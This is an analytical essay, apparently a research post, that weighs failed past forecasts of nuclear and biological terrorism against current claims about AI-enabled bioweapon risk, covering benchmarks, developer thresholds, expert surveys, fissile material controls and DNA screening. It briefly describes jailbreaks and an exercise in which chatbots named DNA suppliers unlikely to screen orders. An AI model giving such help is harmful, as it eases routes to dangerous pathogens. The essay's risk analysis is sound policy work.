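| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–2007 | An insurgent network and a widely available industrial chemical | Chlorine bombs | None from chlorine, according to the CIA officer in charge of stopping them |
| Islamic State, 2015–2017 | Some 30,000 fighters, and at its height control of more people than live in New York City | Weak mustard agent in bombs and rockets | Bergen gives no total, but says such weapons killed few |

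Aum Shinrikyo also tried for four years to produce biological weapons and failed. The anthrax letters infected 17 people besides those they killed, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The letters were the deadliest biological attack in the table. The man responsible had skills and equipment that no known terrorist group has matched, while money and manpower did little to help the others in the table.

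Whether the Iraqi bombings count as chemical attacks depends on how the term is defined. The CIA officer, Charles Faddis, told Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. A chlorine bomb whose explosion kills many people is literally a chemical attack that inflicts numerous fatalities, and the bombings took place within five years after Lugar's survey. Booker and colleagues nevertheless wrote that none of the attacks in the survey had occurred. That is the sensible reading, because the experts were surely thinking of deaths from the chemical, but the survey's wording leaves room for dispute.

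The Islamic State's use of mustard agent also raises the question of whether battlefield attacks count as terrorism. The group used chlorine dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces, in what was by then a war between armies. There has been hardly any chemical terrorism since 2001 if such attacks are excluded, but a great deal if they are included, though nearly all of the attacks killed few people. Including them therefore doesn't change the answer to Lugar's question about "numerous fatalities", but it does change the answer to whether terrorists would use a chemical weapon at all.

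### A wider class and a narrower one

We could also compare AI claims with forecasts of large terrorist attacks of any kind. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) used a statistical model of past attacks to estimate the chance of one that would kill at least 2,749 people, roughly the number who died at the World Trade Center. If terrorism continued at its recent rate, the chance of at least one such attack worldwide between 2012 and 2021 was 19 to 46 percent, depending on how the model treated the deadliest attacks. If attacks fell to about a fifth of that rate, the chance was 4 to 12 percent.

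Killings in war zones also make this forecast harder to judge. No attack on that scale followed, unless we count the 2014 massacre around Sinjar, where by most estimates the Islamic State killed between 2,000 and 5,000 Yazidis, mainly with guns.

The model's forecast overlaps with the averages that Lugar's experts gave for biological and chemical attacks. The model applies a formula to old data, so a high forecast needn't come from a wish to raise awareness or win funding. But the class of attacks it covers is too broad for judging claims about AI and disease. Most are shootings and bombings, and their frequency is little evidence of how many people could cause an epidemic.

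The narrower alternative is to consider only attacks as bad as the ones people now fear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for example, experts estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. No terrorist has come close to that. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* points out that global catastrophes of this kind have no historical record, so it relies on sources including an informal survey whose answers it calls "highly subjective and unreliable".

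Even the chance that a biological attack would succeed without AI is partly a guess, because researchers have to estimate it for a hypothetical attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with hacking, where researchers can use records of real break-ins to learn how often attackers succeed at each step.

Forecasts like Lugar's and Boddie's are therefore the best available for judging the forecasters, but not for estimating the risk itself. They concern the right kind of weapon, and their deadlines have passed. But their thresholds were far lower than those in the AI forecasts, so nobody can correct a current estimate simply by dividing it by the old error. GovAI's report puts the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15 percent a year before any help from AI, or 1.5 percent a decade, compared with 32.6 percent in Lugar's survey and 57.5 percent in Boddie's.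 Part of the gap is because an epidemic is much rarer than an attack that affects 100 people. The rest may be because the forecaster has already lowered the estimate to allow for past errors, so a sceptic who lowers it again could be correcting for the same error twice.

### How much carries over to AI

The biological and chemical forecasts strengthen the discount argument. Its fourth premise, that the two threats are alike enough for the error to carry over, looked weak when the only evidence came from nuclear weapons. Experts also seem to have overestimated attacks that require no fissile material, by a factor of about three where the error can be measured. But that figure rests on one count that may have been bad luck and one base rate based on a single attack.

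But the reason the attacks didn't happen is different. Hardly anyone made a serious attempt to get a nuclear bomb, whereas a second database that Ackerman and his co-authors use contains 107 incidents of bioterrorism up to 2017, including plots and attempts to acquire germs or toxins. The forecasters were right that people would try. They overestimated either how many would try to kill on a large scale or how many of those would succeed, and the difference matters a great deal.

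Many of the 107 probably never aimed at mass murder. About 17 percent of the incidents involved people with private grudges or delusions, who most often attack individuals. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats it as a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. If so few people died because the attackers didn't want mass casualties, AI changes little, because a chatbot that explains a laboratory procedure doesn't give its user a motive to start an epidemic.

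Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State wanted to kill large numbers of people, and they had the money and recruits to try. They fell short because they couldn't make good enough weapons. AI might lower this obstacle, so their failures are a weaker guide to the future than they were in 2015. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws a similar conclusion from the anthrax letters and raises the concern that people with less knowledge and poorer equipment than Ivins could carry out such attacks.

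All these forecasts predate capable AI, although the last three years of Boddie's decade came after the release of ChatGPT. But people were already predicting that new technology would soon make biological weapons easy to create. One of Lugar's respondents wrote in 2004 or 2005 that "biological advances will make it too easy for terrorists to create weapons". Biology has advanced a great deal in the two decades since, and terrorists have still not created such weapons. That should make us slower to accept the same prediction about AI, unless the person making it can name an obstacle that earlier advances left in place and show that AI removes it.

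## What is claimed about AI, from test scores to probabilities of attack

Current claims about the danger from AI are of four kinds: that a model passed a test, that it gives its users uplift, that its developer added safeguards because it couldn't rule out a danger, and that an attack has some stated probability. Allison, Garwin and Lugar's experts made only the last kind of claim about nuclear terrorism. Their failed forecasts therefore count much more against a forecaster who gives odds on an epidemic than against a company that publishes a test score, though the news may present both as warning about AI and bioweapons.

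### Test results

BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Human experts score 38.4 percent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 45.1 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini and 44.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These scores record what the models have already done, and anyone with the test can check them, so the failed nuclear forecasts give no reason to doubt them.

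The implications of these results are much less clear. The model that beat the experts still got more than half the answers wrong. Whether AI had overtaken biologists in 2025 also depended on the test. On ProtocolQA, another test of fixing faulty protocols, experts scored 79 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9 percent.

Newer tests come closer to real research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several that OpenAI reported in November 2026. In one, seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, so the model could not have read the answers, and it had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. In another, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check its work. A simulation can test planning but not the physical lab work, where sceptics expect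 terrorists to fail.

### Uplift, and where developers draw the line

A controlled trial can test a claim of uplift, but developers usually make a looser claim about what a model *could* help someone do. Anthropic, for example, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a dangerous weapon and use it. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which normally require rare expertise.

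Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to gentic.news. It concluded the same about the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training synthesise a known weapon, but could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

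The second half of that verdict depends on a definition that Anthropic has changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who pose a threat, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give people who pose a threat significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to say that its models met the threshold.

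In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers models replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. A model might, for example, let a competent team work three times as fast without replacing anyone on it. It is also hard to accuse Anthropic of simple alarmism, since its change to the threshold makes its models look safer.

Outsiders can check such verdicts only in part. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the judgment on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that this judgment depends heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was an RNA design task from May 2026. Still, if Anthropic is wrong about what its models can do, a better test could show it, and nobody would have to wait for an attack to find out.

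### Precautions

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and added the safeguards that rating requires, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier that year, Anthropic had applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model required them. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with safeguards, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", which is a weaker claim than saying it has them.

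OpenAI added safeguards as a precaution, before it had definitive evidence of danger. Ten years without an attack would not show that OpenAI was wrong to add them, just as a clear scan doesn't show that a doctor was wrong to check for cancer. The nuclear record bears on such precautions only indirectly. If it suggests that an attack is less likely, it also makes safeguards less valuable, but a filter can be worthwhile even when an attack is very unlikely.

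Gentic.news argues that the formal verdicts are biased towards reassurance. A developer that counts a threshold as uncrossed until tests prove otherwise will tend to report "not crossed" when the tests are inconclusive. Critics found the opposite bias in the nuclear forecasts. The bias towards reassurance made little practical difference with Mythos 5, because Anthropic applied protections against both known and new weapons, but it would matter for a company that acted only on the verdict.

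### The 2025 forecasting study

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published what it called the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The study's 46 experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. More than three quarters had a doctorate, and 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute also recruited 22 superforecasters. According to TIME, it surveyed both groups between December 2024 and February 2025.

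The institute asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. The institute then asked how the answer would change if AI had acquired various abilities by early 2026. The experts' median rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

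In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up for the same institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues note that "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents. It also includes attacks by states. The probability of an epidemic started by terrorists must therefore be lower than 0.3 percent, but it could rise more steeply than the headline figure. If accidents make up half of the 0.3 percent and AI doesn't affect them, the risk of a deliberate epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.35 percent, which is a ninefold increase rather than a fivefold one.

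The experts expected two safeguards to remove most of the added risk. Companies would keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median forecast was 1.25 percent, but it fell to 0.4 percent with both safeguards in place. The safeguards would together remove 0.85 of the added 0.95 percentage points, or about 89 percent.

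Neither condition fully holds today. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, according to a Science article listed by Homeland Security Newswire, but the forecast assumed that other major economies would do the same. Companies still release capable open models, which anyone can run without the developer's filters. The filters on closed models also change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts for measuring which biology questions a model refuses. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent, though most models changed little over the month.

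This design avoids a problem with Allison's forecast, which applied only if governments did nothing new. The 2025 experts gave one estimate without the new safeguards and another with them, so they can't later choose whichever fits the outcome.

### Should the forecast now be 1.5 percent?

OpenAI's o3 soon met the condition for the higher number. In April 2025 SecureBio found that it matched a top team of virologists on the test, a result most participants had not expected until after 2030. This does not necessarily mean that the experts' forecast is now 1.5 percent a year.

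For a single consistent forecaster, this would be correct. Her overall forecast has to be an average of her forecasts for each case, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. If *q* is her probability that AI will pass the test in time, and *r* is the risk if it doesn't, then

0.3 = 1.5*q* + *r*(1 − *q*).

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can be at most 20 percent, which fits the general belief that success was years away. If *q* was 10 percent, *r* was about 0.17 percent. Once she learns that AI has passed, only the 1.5 percent estimate still applies.

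But forecasters did not change their estimates that much. Later in 2025, after SecureBio published its result, Parry and her colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely an almost identical event was in 2028. Their median estimate was still 0.3 percent, even though the definition now also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. It fell to 0.2 percent among those who answered again after learning that mid-2025 models had given novices no significant uplift in a laboratory trial.

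Some of the gap may come from surveying different people, or from the safeguards that companies had added by then. But when respondents to the follow-up assumed that a future trial would find that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, their median forecast rose only to 0.7 percent. It is odd that a fivefold improvement in actual laboratory work led to a forecast less than half the 1.5 percent that the first group gave for an AI passing a test of virology questions. The first group probably expected an AI that could pass the test to be far more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be. So the 1.5 percent is better evidence of what experts feared from such an AI in early 2025 than of what they believe now.

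News coverage made the result sound more alarming. TIME reported that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely "than they were just a year ago". The 0.3 percent was a forecast for 2028, not an estimate of the risk a year earlier, and the question concerned epidemics that might never become pandemics.

### Past and present numbers compared

Over ten years, the period of Allison's forecast, a risk of 1.5 percent a year comes to 14 percent, and 0.3 percent a year comes to 3 percent. His 51 percent is between three and four times the higher figure and 17 times the lower one. The events are at least similar in scale, since a nuclear explosion in a city might also kill a hundred thousand people.

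The table assumes that the risk stays the same every year. Only the figures in bold are the forecasters' own.

| Forecast | Event | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | Terrorist nuclear explosion | 6.9% | **51%** |
| Lugar survey, 2005, median | Nuclear attack by terrorists or a state | 2.2% | **20%** |
| Lugar survey, 2005, mean | Biological terrorism with "numerous fatalities" | 3.9% | **32.6%** |
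| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | **0.3%** | 3% |
| Same, if AI matches top virologists | Same | **1.5%** | 14% |
| Same, if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | Same | **1.25%** | 12% |
| Same, with safeguards and DNA screening | Same | **0.4%** | 4% |
| GovAI, 2025 | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | **0.15%** | 1.5% |
| Same, if AI coaches the attacker | Same | **1.0%** | 10% |

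Anyone who uses the old failures to dismiss the new forecasts has to account for this difference. A decade without an epidemic would be the expected result even at 1.5 percent a year, which amounts to about a 14 percent chance over the decade. But that is not far below the Lugar median of 20 percent, so the most alarming biological forecasts resemble the moderate nuclear ones.

### Have forecasters already applied a discount?

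The low numbers alone don't show that forecasters corrected for past errors, since they might think epidemics are harder to start than Allison thought nuclear explosions were. The inputs to the forecasts are better evidence, and Luca Righetti published his in the GovAI report.

Righetti estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them would be stopped, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic, which he puts at about 20 percent. Dividing his 0.15 percent annual chance of an epidemic by that 20 percent gives 0.75 percent, so before any help from AI he expects a capable attacker to make the attempt and escape detection about once in 130 years. With AI coaching in both laboratory work and planning, he expects this about once in 20 years. In Matthew Bunn's nuclear model, terrorists obtain a weapon or the material for one about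 once in eight years.

The nuclear forecasters' biggest mistake seems to have been expecting too many groups to make a serious effort. Righetti assumes that in any year only about 0.3 in a million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make such a virus, and an even smaller share of people with less training. He also cites Bunn, Mueller and the Lugar survey, so he knew how badly experts had disagreed about terrorism. His number may still be wrong, but not because he assumed that many people want to commit mass murder.

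His result depends mainly on the number of people who could succeed. In his model, AI coaching raises that number from 89,000 to 981,000, and Righetti also assumes that it makes people without a doctorate twice as likely to try. Anyone who thinks his estimate is too high should say which of these inputs is too high. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower median estimates, 0.1 percent a year without AI and 0.6 percent with it.

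The agreement between experts and superforecasters is also some evidence against discounting the estimates much further because experts may worry too much about the threats they study, though superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about much more common events. The uncertainty around the medians is enormous. Righetti's 90 percent range with AI coaching is 0.15 to 13 percent a year. The top of that range amounts to 75 percent over a decade, well above Allison's forecast.

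Some other current forecasts show no sign of a discount. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. Those who assessed weapons and cyberattacks gave a mean probability of 21 percent that AI would contribute to a catastrophe of that kind by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions, and 12 percent if governments and companies took cost-effective ones. By comparison, Lugar's experts gave a mean probability of 16.4 percent for a nuclear attack within five years.

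The 21 percent, however, covers more than mass killing. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that did enough financial damage would count even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

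Their experts also gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks, and more than 5 percent to the other six. Together, these imply that at least 2.1 of the risks would be expected to end in catastrophe within five years. This total doesn't depend on how closely the risks are linked, though a single disaster could count toward several of them. The total seems very high, and a second panel of AI experts was less pessimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost 100 billion dollars by 2050, and a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. This implies about a 31 percent chance by 2035. The 21 percent from Saeri's panel would reach 38 percent by then if the risk continued at the same rate, even though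 it covers only weapons and cyberattacks and has a far higher threshold for deaths.

The failed nuclear forecasts are a much stronger reason to doubt Saeri's 21 percent than the biosecurity experts' 0.3 percent. Unfortunately, the 21 percent is more newsworthy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported it as one-in-five odds of dangerous AI weapons or other harm "that could kill millions", omitting that the estimate also covered purely financial catastrophes.

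### Claims that nobody can score

Years without an epidemic will tell us little about whether the biosecurity experts were right. A year without one has a 99.7 percent chance if the annual risk is 0.3 percent, and a 98.5 percent chance if it is 1.5 percent. Each such year is therefore only 1.012 times as likely under the lower figure, and it would take about 247 of them to favour that figure by 20 to 1. The forecast that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent is even harder to check, because we can't observe the same period both with and without them.

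Many warnings, unlike those forecasts, are too vague to argue about. Anthropic described the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview's help with known weapons as "very low but not negligible", according to *CB Threat Models*. That could mean one chance in a thousand a year or one in a million. If an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, Righetti's central estimate, the first probability implies an average of 2,500 deaths a year and the second an average of 2.5.

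Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader Axios asks in private names a killer pathogen as their biggest worry. It calls this scenario plausible but not likely and gives no date, so the claim would not be proved wrong if no such pathogen ever appeared. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic wrote that its best models have shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people developing such weapons. Without a definition of "meaningful", almost any useful answer about chemistry would make this true.

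The June 2026 letter from AI executives said only that there was "a real possibility" that knowledge barriers would erode. The headline of Fortune's article on the letter, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), presented this as a warning that AI "is making it too easy" to create bioweapons. The executives didn't make that claim, which is easier to test than the one in their letter.

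Vague claims can become testable later. In 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It set no deadline, so a trial that finds no uplift can't refute the warning, but a trial that finds a large uplift in a later model would confirm it.

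## Fissile material as a barrier, and whether biology has an equivalent

Premise 4 of the discount argument is that nuclear terrorism and AI-enabled attacks are similar enough for forecasts about AI to repeat the error in the nuclear forecasts. But the weapons depend on very different materials. Fissile material is a *chokepoint* for nuclear weapons, meaning an input so scarce and hard to make that controlling it stops people from building the weapon. If a lack of fissile material stopped terrorists, and nothing similar prevents them from causing an epidemic, the absence of nuclear terrorism since 2001 is weak evidence about AI-enabled attacks.

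### Why terrorists can't make their own

Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, explain that every type of nuclear explosive needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, most commonly highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Mined uranium can't be used directly because, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the form that sustains the reaction. Enrichment raises that share by separating uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238, which is difficult and expensive because the two are chemically and physically very similar. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics*, calls enrichment the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so states make it in reactors and separate it from the radioactive spent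 fuel.

Enriching uranium and producing plutonium both require large industrial plants, and no terrorist group has ever built one. A group that wants a bomb must therefore steal the fissile material, buy it or persuade a state to supply it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For natural uranium it is 10 tonnes, which contains about 70 kilograms of uranium-235. This is more than 25 kilograms presumably because enrichment never recovers all of the uranium-235.

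*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore 2025) explains that these figures are not the minimum for a bomb, though people often treat them that way. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. America's nuclear regulator is stricter still, and NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* puts 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in the highest of its three risk categories. The ten thefts of highly enriched uranium that John Mueller counted came to about 7 kilograms, which is well below the IAEA's figure but might exceed the regulator's.

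### How well governments count and guard it

Fissile material is scarce only for those without access to existing stocks. According to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the independent International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Together these amount to more than 100,000 "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a nuclear bomb could be made. Most of the uranium is in weapons or available for them.

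Relatively few governments hold weapons-usable material. *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), puts the number at 24 countries, though another NTI page gives 22, probably because it leaves out countries with less than a kilogram. Over the past two decades, 25 countries have got rid of all they had. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for much of this work, says that since 1996 it has removed more than 7,350 kilograms of uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries or confirmed its disposal. That is only 0.4 percent of the present world stock, but it would be enough for about 300 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

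The makers of a common medical isotope have also stopped using highly enriched uranium. At the turn of the century, they used 40 to 50 kilograms of it a year.

But progress has slowed. In 2026, Venezuela became the first country in eight years to clear out its civilian uranium, although the public had not known that it had any. In 2023, NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reported that the median security score of countries with weapons-usable material had fallen for the first time, and that eight countries had enlarged their stocks.

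Based on IPFM's figures, less than 1 percent of the world's highly enriched uranium and about 29 percent of its separated plutonium are under international safeguards or monitoring. For the rest, outsiders must trust the owners' records. Even very accurate records might not be enough. If the owners knew where 99.99 percent of the world's highly enriched uranium was, the missing 0.01 percent would weigh 124 kilograms, or about five significant quantities.

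Iran shows what happens when inspectors lose track of nuclear material. They visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since the American and Israeli strikes that month. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The uranium is enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), so it contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits the IAEA director's warning that it could be enough for ten bombs.

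The Iranian government presumably knows where its uranium is and has strong reason to guard it. But a government at war can lose control of a site, and outsiders would then not know how much uranium was missing. The chokepoint therefore depends on governments continuing to maintain it.

Some material has already leaked. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) counts 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was out of official control, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Very few involved material that could be used in a bomb. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* counts 12 cases with enriched uranium and two with plutonium up to 2019. The amounts tend to be small. Oleg Khinsagov's deal involved 100 grams, and a buyer would have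 needed at least 250 deals of that size to reach a significant quantity.

### Why pathogens are harder to control

Stolen bacteria can multiply, unlike stolen uranium. A bacterium that divides once an hour has nearly 17 million descendants after a day if someone keeps them fed and alive. Losing a gram of uranium is therefore a small mistake, but a single vial missing from a laboratory may be all a thief needs to start with.

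Pathogens also occur in nature, so nobody can gather them all in a few guarded buildings. Growing them takes little space, and the equipment has many ordinary uses. An enrichment plant is much more conspicuous. The IAEA could watch the traffic around Iran's plants on commercial satellite images even without access to them. A small biological laboratory is hard to distinguish from other laboratories, or from any other building when seen from above.

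A pathogen's genetic sequence is information, and a laboratory can in principle build some viruses from synthetic DNA. Governments could ship the last highly enriched uranium out of Venezuela, but they can't recall a published sequence.

Smallpox comes closest to having a chokepoint. It no longer occurs in nature, and officially only one American and one Russian laboratory keep the virus. But controlling those stocks protects the public only if nobody can recreate the virus, so controls on synthetic DNA matter as well.

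The drawback for an attacker is that living organisms are unpredictable, as Lentzos and colleagues stress. Although a germ is easier to get than uranium, it is much harder to keep in the condition an attacker wants.

### The controls that biology does have

Governments restrict access to the most dangerous strains. In the United States, laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government, which vets the people who work with them. This makes theft harder, but it can't stop a scientist who passes the vetting and then turns to crime, as the FBI believes Bruce Ivins did. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argued in the CTC Sentinel in 2022 that the most significant new biological risks come largely from knowledgeable insiders, proxies of hostile states and irresponsible experimenters. The insiders and experimenters may already have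 lawful access to a laboratory.

About forty governments coordinate their export licences for listed pathogens and specialised equipment through the Australia Group. But nobody could license every incubator and centrifuge, and much of what a small laboratory needs is commonly used in breweries, hospitals or schools.

Another control is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The seller checks whether the customer is legitimate and whether the sequence comes from something dangerous. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to an order by President Biden that made screening a condition of federal research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the resulting framework of April 2024, which required scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened.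 The framework also covered the makers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. In July 2026 Congress's researchers still could not establish whether anyone had done so, according to the legislative news site Legis1 (2026). The administration has since issued a new policy, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that it covers only federally funded science, which leaves out customers who pay with private money. Many large suppliers still screen voluntarily, under a common protocol from their trade consortium.

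A bill pending in the Senate would close much of this gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in January 2026. It would have the secretary of commerce require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that the bill has a Democratic co-sponsor, covers anyone selling to American customers, and provides for audits in which testers try to get past the screening.

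Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on synthesis screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States. This seems more promising than waiting for a treaty, but it would not affect suppliers with no American customers. Hopkins also warns of deadlock in Congress and of companies gaining too much influence over their own regulation.

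Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, argues in the CTC Sentinel that no single measure can eliminate the risk, but that several together can reduce it substantially. How much they reduce it depends on whether an attacker has to get past all of them. If attackers must pass three independent controls that each stop 70 percent of them, only 2.7 percent get through. But guards on stored strains and checks on DNA orders protect different routes to a pathogen. An attacker who can use either route will choose the less protected one, so adding protection to the other achieves little.

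AI might help with that choice. Lentzos and colleagues describe an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots gave students the names of DNA suppliers thought unlikely to screen orders. That information would be useless if every supplier had to screen. None of these controls is a chokepoint, but universal screening would remove one of the easiest routes.

### Does the difference defeat the discount?

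Some argue that the failed forecasts of nuclear terrorism are no reason to doubt a forecast about AI and disease. In their view, nuclear terrorists failed because they couldn't get fissile material, which AI can't supply, and biological terrorists would face no such obstacle.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a group that wants a nuclear bomb has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material and then a 1 in 10 chance of completing the remaining steps. Its chance of success is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a group that wants to start an epidemic has a 1 in 2 chance of getting a suitable pathogen, but only a 1 in 5,000 chance of completing the rest. Its chance of success is also 1 in 10,000, so we would expect the same long history of failure from both.

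If both groups had an adviser so good that every step after the first was certain to work, the nuclear group's chance would rise to 1 in 1,000 and the biological group's to 1 in 2. No such adviser exists, and someone would still have to do the work by hand. But groups with the same record of failure can have very different prospects, depending on which step caused the failures.

The argument assumes that the nuclear forecasters were wrong about fissile material, which is doubtful. They knew uranium was hard to get, and Allison wrote his book to persuade governments to lock it up. Their clearest mistake was expecting too many groups to attempt nuclear terrorism.

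Still, the chokepoint may explain part of that mistake, since a group that knows it can't get uranium has little reason to try to build a bomb. If so, we should see more attempts with weapons that don't need uranium. Judging by the 107 recorded bioterrorism incidents, we do, even allowing for those that never aimed at mass murder. This suggests that some groups would have attempted nuclear terrorism if they had been able to get uranium.

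A sceptic can object that biological and chemical attackers also failed, though they faced no barrier like the need for fissile material. Something other than material must have stopped Aum Shinrikyo's work on biological weapons, most plausibly a lack of skill, poor organisation or trouble with delivery. Ackerman and his co-authors divide making a biological weapon into getting a starting culture, growing it, preparing it and fitting it to a means of dispersal. Even if the first step is fairly easy, an attacker must still complete the other three.

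The number of failures doesn't prove much by itself. If we count Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State as three serious attempts at mass killing with germs or chemicals, three failures are compatible, at the usual 5 percent threshold, with a success rate as high as 63 percent per attempt (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.05). The objection is persuasive because of how the groups failed. Aum's biological program failed because its weapons didn't work, despite years of effort and ample funds, and not because the group was caught before it could use them.

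The objection explains why past attacks failed, but it relies on barriers that information might lower, unlike a lack of uranium. A good explanation might well help someone who doesn't know why their experiment failed. Better planning might also let a few people do what once took a large organisation. AI could therefore have the most effect on the obstacles that the sceptic uses to explain past failures.

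One weakness of that reply is that information was becoming easier to find long before AI. Lentzos and colleagues note that a person with above-average search skills could already find much, if not all, of what a chatbot offers, and biological attacks stayed rare throughout the internet's first decades. If publishing the instructions made little difference, clarifying them should make little difference too. The reply works only if AI offers something that published papers don't, such as advice on what went wrong in a particular attempt, and only for skills that someone can learn from advice. That excludes at least some of the tacit knowledge people gain by practice.

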